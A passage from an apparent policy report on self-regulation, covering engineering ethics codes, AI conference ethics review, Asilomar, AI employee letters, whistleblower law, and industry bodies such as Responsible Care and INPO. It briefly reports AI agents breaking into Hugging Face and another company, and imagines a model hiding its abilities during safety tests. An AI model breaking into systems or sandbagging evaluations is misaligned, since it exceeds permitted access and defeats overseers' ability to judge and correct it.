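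Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* sets out the council's reasons. The Texas board wanted licences to protect the public, but an ACM panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would do so. Software had no equivalent of building codes, and ACM's involvement might lead people to think the problem was solved. The Texas scheme also covered only consultants, so engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems could ignore it. A later statement in Communications of the ACM added that candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The panel was divided. Some members thought licensing was inevitable and ACM should help improve it, and some hoped it would push the field to mature.

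The argument about testing would apply to frontier AI today, since no exam can show that somebody will build a safe model. But a medical licence doesn't guarantee safe surgery either. It shows that a doctor has reached a minimum level of competence, and a board can revoke it. The point about consultants is harder to answer, because a board has no power over company employees who don't need a licence.

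Supporters of licensing carried on without ACM. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and two other engineering organisations as developers of a national exam, which began in 2013. NCEES, the council that ran it, counted 81 candidates over five sittings, and only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. It discontinued the exam after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blames a compulsory preliminary exam in general engineering, for which many competent software engineers weren't prepared. They also had little reason to prepare, because most could work without a licence. Years earlier, teachers at Rice University in Houston had written in Communications of the ACM that licensing was "basically invisible" in the Texas software industry.

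### What ACM and IEEE ask of engineers

ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018, for the first time since 1992. The 2018 code tells members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing them while people use it, or not deploy it. As written, this goes further than the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, none of which forbids the release of a dangerous model, but the heaviest penalty ACM can impose is expulsion.

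IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, gives engineers a procedure for turning values into design requirements. Suppose a company is designing a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren. The team first describes how people will use the chatbot and whom it will affect, including parents and teachers. It asks these people what matters to them, and considers the chatbot's likely benefits and harms, its effect on the children's character, and the duties the company owes them. The team then ranks the values it has found, and senior managers commit to the ranking.

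Next, the team turns each value into requirements. Privacy might become a rule that nobody uses a child's questions for advertising, and then a technical requirement to delete transcripts after 30 days. The team works out how each requirement could fail, adds safeguards, and keeps a record that connects every feature to the value behind it. If a manager later wants to keep the transcripts longer, an engineer who objects can point to a document that the manager's bosses approved.

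Like ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE 7000 leaves the important judgements to the company, which can rank privacy below revenue as long as it records its reasons. The procedure also works best when a team can say who will use the product and for what. That is much harder for a general-purpose model, and some of the model's possible risks, such as a pandemic, extend to everyone.

### Does reading a code change what engineers do?

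In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen group of 78 read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, mostly based on dilemmas that developers had described online.

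Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

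With about 50 professionals in each group, this experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that stopped one developer in ten from doing something wrong. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code adds to a general appeal. And it measured what people said they would do after reading a document once, not what they do after years in a profession that punishes misconduct. Still, ACM evidently can't expect much from just showing people its code.

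A real example may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But McNamara and his colleagues didn't choose at random which students knew about the scandal, so students who follow the news may have been more cautious to begin with.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) found that people became much more aware of ethical problems, and much better at reasoning about them, after discussing such problems in small groups with the help of AI agents. But the study only compared the same people before and after the exercise, and people who are more aware of ethical problems won't necessarily defy a manager.

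*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers, who coordinate a product's development, and a survey of 303 people in similar jobs. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had clear principles. Product managers could take steps that took few resources, such as protecting private data, on their own, but they needed the organisation's support to commission an audit or delay a launch. A survey can't prove that the leaders caused the difference, because careful managers may choose careful employers. Still, as in the McNamara study, an individual's principles seem to matter less than what the employer will tolerate.

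### The NeurIPS impact statements

Academic conferences have a sanction that ACM lacks, because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society, and reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. The conference received over 9,400 submissions that year. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 flagged papers with good technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

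*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analyses the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, which is reasonable, since a mathematical proof may have no obvious use. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", though Ashurst and her colleagues call this a crude measure. They also cite a survey in which most authors spent less than two hours on their statement.

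Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and covered misuse, fairness and energy consumption. OpenAI was already offering customers access to GPT-3 by the time of the conference. The statement may have informed other researchers, but the company decided whether to release the model.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. In the new checklist, authors reported whether they had discussed negative effects on society, and answering "no" was not in itself a reason to reject the paper. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, so it competed with the technical results for space. Ethics reviewers could comment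 on a paper but not reject it. The conference's chairs kept that power for extreme cases. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists lead researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

The more recent *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers rejected or withdrawn from ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes its reviews of rejected papers. It found 2,498 submissions with ethics flags, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and traced 446 of these to a later public version. Of those 446 papers, 217 showed no visible response to the concern, and another 153 mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76, or 17%, showed a change in methods or procedures, such as a new safety evaluation or tighter access to data.

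The 17% could be too high as a measure of the reviewers' influence, because some authors would have made those changes anyway. It could also be too low, because the study leaves out abandoned projects and flagged papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers could influence authors until the end. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. The researchers suggest requiring authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit elsewhere. This would take little effort and would make it harder to escape a criticism by changing conferences.

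Even a much stricter conference would have little influence over frontier developers, because they don't need to publish there. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published its own report and withheld the model's size and training details.

### Why the Asilomar rules worked

The best example of scientists restraining themselves comes from biology. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he held off.

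In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but the field was small and a scientist who broke the moratorium couldn't easily have published the results.

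About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets, controlled air pressure and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

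In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. Scientists with NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it. Private companies were free to ignore them, although most said they would comply. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

Berg and his colleagues succeeded partly because they asked for little. The full pause lasted seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, so most biologists could carry on working. The people calling for it did this research themselves, and their peers trusted them to understand the danger. Laboratories could also apply containment straight away, because they already handled dangerous microbes. Most of the researchers depended on public money, so one agency could make the rules binding without a new law.

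Frontier AI has few of these advantages. Investors and customers fund its developers, so no public funder can cut them off. A seven-month pause in training would delay their main product, and a competitor that carried on could take their customers. Leading researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, and there is no agreed method for containing a very capable model, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An AI pause would be easier in one respect, because it would need the consent of only a handful of companies, while the Asilomar organisers had to persuade laboratories around the world.

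Asilomar also doesn't show whether scientists would keep safety rules for decades against the wishes of a large industry, because its rules held during a few years when commercial stakes were fairly low. The feared accidents didn't happen, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979 as scientists became more confident that the work was safe. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the moratorium was a mistake.

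### What employees can force a company to do

AI researchers don't have a licence that a professional association could revoke, but they have leverage over their employers because they can leave. A few companies compete for people who can train the most capable models, and a team that leaves can be working for a rival within weeks.

Employees have changed company policy before. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the weapons promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

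OpenAI's staff were even more powerful in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and the board reinstated him within days. But employees' leverage helps safety only when they want to use it for that purpose, and OpenAI's staff were defending the company's leadership against a board whose job was to put the mission before profit. Many also stood to lose money if a planned share sale fell through.

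On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, employees of several rival AI developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these tools would make it possible to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Employees could sign this request much more easily than a demand to slow down now.

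*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list saved that day, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 and mentions among the signatories OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day.

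The endorsements make the letter more persuasive to a government, which can no longer assume that the whole industry opposes slowing down. They also make it weak evidence of employees' power, because staff asked for something their bosses were willing to support. The companies had their own reasons to agree. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company might prefer that everyone slow down but fears falling behind if it does so alone. A government-backed arrangement would solve that problem, and until one exists, a company can endorse the idea without changing its plans.

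The letter required nothing of the signatories or their employers. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Axios reports that Altman attributed the pause to the break-in. He also said that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development". This was a notable change of tone, since he had long favoured speed, but it was not a commitment.

A letter can still help employees to act together later. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI staff published an open letter opposing pressure from the Department of War to abandon ethical limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that dividing the companies works only "if none of us know where the others stand". Similarly, one engineer who refuses a task might just lose their job, while 200 people who know that they agree could delay a release.

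### Resignations and whistleblower law

Some employees have left instead. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling much more capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI broke up his team, and he joined Anthropic the same month. His departure embarrassed OpenAI and gave a competitor an experienced researcher, but it left OpenAI with one fewer senior employee to object to the next release.

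Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation a month earlier had a clearer result. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it wouldn't take back anyone's shares. So his refusal made it safer for others to speak out, although it didn't change how OpenAI tested or released its models.

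American whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report lawbreaking. This leaves a serious gap in AI, because a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has done nothing illegal. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

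This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Suppose an engineer who works on making a model faster discovers that it can hide its abilities during safety tests. If the company hasn't broken a law, SB 53 may not protect her when she reports it, but a colleague on the safety team could report the same thing and sue if the company fired him for it. The law protects neither of them if they go to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would cover more workers, including contractors, who report serious dangers from AI.

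The EU's general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, but it normally protects only reports of a breach of the law, so someone who reports a danger that the Act doesn't address may not be protected.

Even with a good law, a whistleblower faces a long lawsuit and has few potential employers, all of whom will know what happened. Advocates could help by paying for independent lawyers and supporting whistleblowers while they look for work. This would probably help an engineer with something to report more than another code of ethics would, and it would give regulators information they can't get from the companies' own declarations.

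## Self-regulation in the electrical, chemical and nuclear industries

Some older industries tried to make all their companies safer through private associations in which the companies took part. In the United States, electrical manufacturers manipulated a rule that almost everyone obeyed, chemical producers adopted rules that seem to have changed little, and nuclear utilities accepted fairly intrusive inspections of one another's plants.

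### How steel producers packed a vote

Conduit is the tubing that carries electric wires through a building's walls and floors. In the late 1970s, the company Carlon wanted to sell a flexible plastic version to compete with steel. It needed to get its product into the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit, revises every three years.

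The code was formally voluntary, but products it left out were very hard to sell. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* explains that many states and cities routinely wrote the code into their laws by reference. Private laboratories used it to decide which electrical products to certify as safe. According to a lawyer at the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with amendments.

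Carlon submitted its proposal in 1978. The NFPA's expert panel first rejected plastic conduit, then accepted it in December 1979. Members attending the annual meeting in May 1980 still had to approve the panel's decision. The NFPA had about 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for at least 30 days could vote.

Allied Tube & Conduit, a steel conduit producer, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members who would vote against plastic. Allied paid the membership fees and expenses of 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together the steel companies had 230 votes, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390. If all 230 votes went against it, the other members voted 390 to 164 in favor.

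Carlon appealed within the NFPA and lost at every stage. The steel companies argued that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, and there was some scientific evidence for this. At oral argument, one justice remarked that the jury had accepted that the companies believed it. The NFPA admitted plastic conduit in 1984, but only for buildings of up to three storeys, so the steel companies may have been partly right about the danger, even though they were also protecting their sales. But when a meeting is packed, the result depends on who buys the most memberships, and it would have been the same if all the evidence had favoured Carlon.

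### Why the courts held Allied responsible

Carlon sued Allied in October 1981 for restraining trade. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process, although it had kept to the letter of the rules. The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

The trial judge threw out the award. Companies in the United States can normally lobby a government together without breaking antitrust law, even if they want a law that will hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court had established this in 1961, in a case about railway companies that ran a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers. Because so many governments copied the electrical code, the judge considered the NFPA "akin to a legislature" and treated Allied's use of recruits as lobbying. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission disagreed, telling the appeal court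 that the protection exists so that citizens can petition their government, and that nobody has a constitutional right to petition a private association.

The appeal court reinstated the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in June 1988. The majority held that the NFPA remained a private body no matter how many legislatures adopted its code, and that its members included competitors with money at stake. Following the voting rules did not excuse Allied. A company can still try to persuade a standards body with evidence, but it risks liability if it fills the meeting with voters who share its commercial interest.

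At oral argument, Carlon's own lawyer accepted that the steel companies could have published a joint pamphlet about the fire risk, and thought they could probably have telephoned existing members and urged them to attend. An advocacy group with nothing to sell would be a less obvious antitrust target than Allied was, but it would be wise to rely on those two methods.

The remedy was slow and incomplete. The final judgment came eight years after the vote. Carlon also claimed damages only for the harm the code did by itself in the market, not for the sales it lost because states had made the code law. Its claim therefore left out the most effective part of what Allied did.

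The NFPA has since lengthened the waiting period. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)* describes a rule that people must have been members for 180 days to vote. This would stop a company from recruiting voters a month before a meeting, though it could still recruit them seven months before.

*American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) established that a standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler safety code, adopted by 46 states, that required a device to cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when, in 1971, a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it with a version that had a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell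 & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. The chairman then wrote the reply, suggesting that it was not safe, and an ASME employee signed it without checking. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to warn customers away from Hydrolevel, which eventually sold its assets for salvage value. The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable because the two men had appeared to speak for it, even if they were acting to help McDonnell & Miller. It reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuses, and that a narrower rule would reward a standards body for not finding out what its volunteers were doing.

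### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company, even those that spent heavily on safety, because most of the public didn't distinguish between them. In polls cited by King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

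The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the codes described how a company should manage its work but not what results it had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how large the reduction had to be. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

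The association didn't check what its members did. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which protected Carlon from a rigged vote, was part of the reason the association found it hard to discipline its worst members, because competitors who jointly punish another company may be restraining trade.

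But there were reasons to think the programme might work anyway. Chief executives would be embarrassed if their peers learned they were behind. Engineers who met regularly could copy one another's methods, some of which would save money as well as reduce pollution. Over time, managers might come to see safety as part of doing their job properly.

Economists had equally good reasons to doubt self-regulation. Lenox (2004) discusses three in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Under adverse selection, the dirtiest companies have the most to gain from joining a scheme, because membership makes them look respectable. Moral hazard means a company may do less once it has joined, since nobody checks. Companies may also free-ride, leaving competitors to pay for improvements that raise everyone's reputation.

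### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Since 1987 the law has required large plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox tracked 246 chemicals and weighted each by how dangerous it was, using the EPA's thresholds for reporting a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

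King and Lenox predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, because large plants usually release more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others. They then measured how far the plant's actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A plant's score improved if it became cleaner compared with similar plants, and stayed the same if its emissions fell only as fast as theirs.

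The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, as one would expect if they had more reputation to lose. They also polluted more than similar companies, which fits the prediction about adverse selection.

In the first comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members by a statistically significant margin. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant. This second test depends mostly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, but they are more confident that it didn't make them better.

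Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. But almost all of the acceleration came from non-members, while members continued to improve at about their earlier pace. Someone who looked only at members' emissions could easily have credited the programme with a reduction that would have happened anyway.

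King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to the companies outside the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study covers only emissions, so it doesn't measure whether a company made its workers safer or prepared well for an accident.

### Later evidence and the move to outside checks

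Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join. If a company joins because it expects trouble at its plants, for example, the programme could seem to cause that trouble. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by using characteristics of a company's other plants, which could influence its decision to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this result and King and Lenox's among the findings that such programmes can be counterproductive.

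Vidovic and colleagues also cite studies that found voluntary programmes quite effective. One of these, by Khanna and Damon, examined a programme run by the EPA, which asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995. A government agency published the results. Responsible Care had no such target, and the companies' own association ran it.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable to Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* found that the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. So the same researchers reached opposite conclusions about two parts of one programme. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may well use good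 advice about a danger that already costs them money and ignore it when the harm falls on others.

The industry eventually stopped relying on companies to assess themselves. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that an outside party would verify a new security programme. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

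A certifier can catch a company that adopted the programme only on paper, which was the main way companies could cheat in the 1990s. But certifying a management system doesn't set a limit on emissions, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the certifier.

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had at first made a similar mistake when a similar valve stuck open there eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

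A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of 1979, the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The standard history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its title refers to what the utilities realised after the accident, that another meltdown anywhere in the country might turn the public against all of them.

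INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to every plant. It also inspects each plant, usually every year or two. A team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks on site. They watch operators, check how the plant maintains its equipment, and interview staff. The loaned staff are hard to fool because they run reactors themselves, and they take new ideas back to their own plants. At the end, INPO grades the plant and discusses its weaknesses with the company's senior managers.

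INPO doesn't publish the grades, but Rees describes how it showed them, with each plant's name, to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant ranked near the bottom had to sit among peers who knew its grade and might suffer if it had an accident. The chemical industry also tried to use embarrassment, but its association relied only on the companies' own reports.

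Poor grades can also cost a utility money. The utilities own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants, so each helps pay for the others' accidents. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Unlike an insurer trying to price the risk of an AI catastrophe, it has a detailed inspection report even for a plant that has never had a serious accident.

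Federal law also gives the companies a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident harms the public and the damage exceeds the plant's own liability cover, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor. A utility with four reactors and a perfect safety record could have owed $252 million for another company's accident.

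The utilities also had less reason than most companies to hide what they knew. In the 1980s most of them were local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by showing one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor better. Chemical companies, by contrast, may help a competitor when they share a cleaner process.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows the limits of what INPO could do by itself. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s and took its concerns to the company's top executives. The executives knew their grades, shared the industry's reputation and paid for the same insurance as other operators, but they made few of the changes INPO wanted.

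In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, received a tip that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. It ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut the plant down within days. The company now had two reactors that earned nothing, had to get its electricity elsewhere, and needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactors.

INPO's opinion became much harder to ignore. In January 1988 it told the company that the problem lay with senior management as well as the operators, and that the recovery plan didn't address this. Within a few months the company's president and chairman had both left. The NRC let the plant begin to restart in 1989, after the new managers had reorganised it.

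INPO had criticized the plant's management both before and after the shutdown. The main change was that the company faced more serious consequences for disagreeing. The publicity must have helped too, since INPO's grades were confidential but the sleeping operators were a national embarrassment. Embarrassment alone wouldn't have kept the reactors closed for two years, though.

The NRC's oversight also fell short. It had its own inspectors at Peach Bottom but learned about the sleeping operators from a tip. Without that tip, it might not have used its power to close the plant until much later.

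INPO can also bring in the regulator, though it rarely does. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of these cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that quarrelled with INPO's inspectors knew that the NRC might intervene.

### Which conditions made the difference

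The three arrangements differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | National Electrical Code, 1980 | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Thousands of members, with a small group of steel producers acting together | About 180 members in an industry of some 1,500 firms | About 55 utilities |
| Common interest in safety | Everyone wanted fewer fires, but steel and plastic producers wanted opposite rules | A shared reputation | A shared reputation, insurer and liability |
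| Inspection | Local officials inspected buildings | Companies assessed themselves | Teams from INPO and other utilities visited plants |
| Regulator | Local officials could reject unsafe wiring, but nobody supervised the vote | The EPA enforced pollution law but not the programme's codes | The NRC could close a reactor |

The utilities could share the cost of inspections more easily because there were few of them, but small numbers also helped the steel producers organise a bloc of voters. Knowing that an industry has few companies is therefore little help in predicting whether an agreement will make anyone safer, unless the companies also want the same thing.

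The utilities' common interest was unusually strong because financial incentives reinforced it. Chemical companies also suffered when a competitor had a disaster, but they could protect their reputation by persuading the public that the industry had changed, which was cheaper than changing it. King and Lenox make this point by contrasting the industry with a fishing village. Villagers who catch too many fish go hungry however good their publicity is, while a chemical company whose waste harms people downstream loses out only if somebody notices and blames it.

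That makes inspection important, and outsiders can do some of it. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care's members weren't improving faster than non-members, but only because a law required every large plant to report its emissions. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. In an industry with no such law, an association that writes its own progress reports could claim success for decades and nobody could check.

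King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. These outsiders can be regulators, independent certifiers or campaigning organisations that publish their findings. King later added that successful programmes also need a forum where members can change the rules. The Peach Bottom case suggests that a certifier or campaigner would not always be enough. INPO was better informed than either is likely to be, and its members had strong reasons to want Peach Bottom fixed, but the plant's owner still resisted until a government agency shut the plant down.

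Most utilities may have needed only INPO's inspections and the opinion of their peers. The threat of closure mattered most for companies that didn't care what their peers thought, and in a dangerous industry one such company can cause the disaster the others are trying to prevent. For the same reason, it matters whether a regulator backs the leading AI companies' agreements with one another.

Three cases can't establish a general rule. These three are well known partly because something dramatic happened, such as a rigged vote or a meltdown, and an association that quietly prevented accidents for 50 years would have attracted less attention. The outcomes also differ in kind, since one is a vote, another is a change in emissions, and the third is a judgement about how well people ran their reactors. INPO had few members, a strong common interest, expert inspectors and a powerful regulator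 together, so we can't tell from its history how it would have done without one of them.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members in the chemical industry, but nobody can do the same for INPO because no similar utilities stayed outside it. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the early 1990s than in 1980, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities had learned from experience. Secrecy makes INPO's contribution even harder to judge, so the public has to take much of its success on trust. Utilities are more willing to admit mistakes to an inspector who won't publish them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep reports it had received from INPO confidential. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only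 a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years without noticing the damage.

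## Safety agreements among the leading AI companies

There are fewer companies building the most capable AI models than there were nuclear utilities, but unlike most of those utilities, the AI companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. Since 2023 they have made safety promises, some jointly and some individually. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, and a few months later both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some valuable work, although no statute required it.

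### How concentrated frontier AI is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A market with 100 equal firms scores 100. If five companies had 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of sales, the market would score 2,650. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

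Nobody can calculate the index reliably for frontier AI, since people disagree about what belongs in the market and companies publish little about their sales. Based on the available figures, though, a few firms appear to be far ahead. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Press estimates for OpenAI ranged from over $40 billion in August to nearly $70 billion in late September. Few newcomers can match established companies' spending on computing power. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

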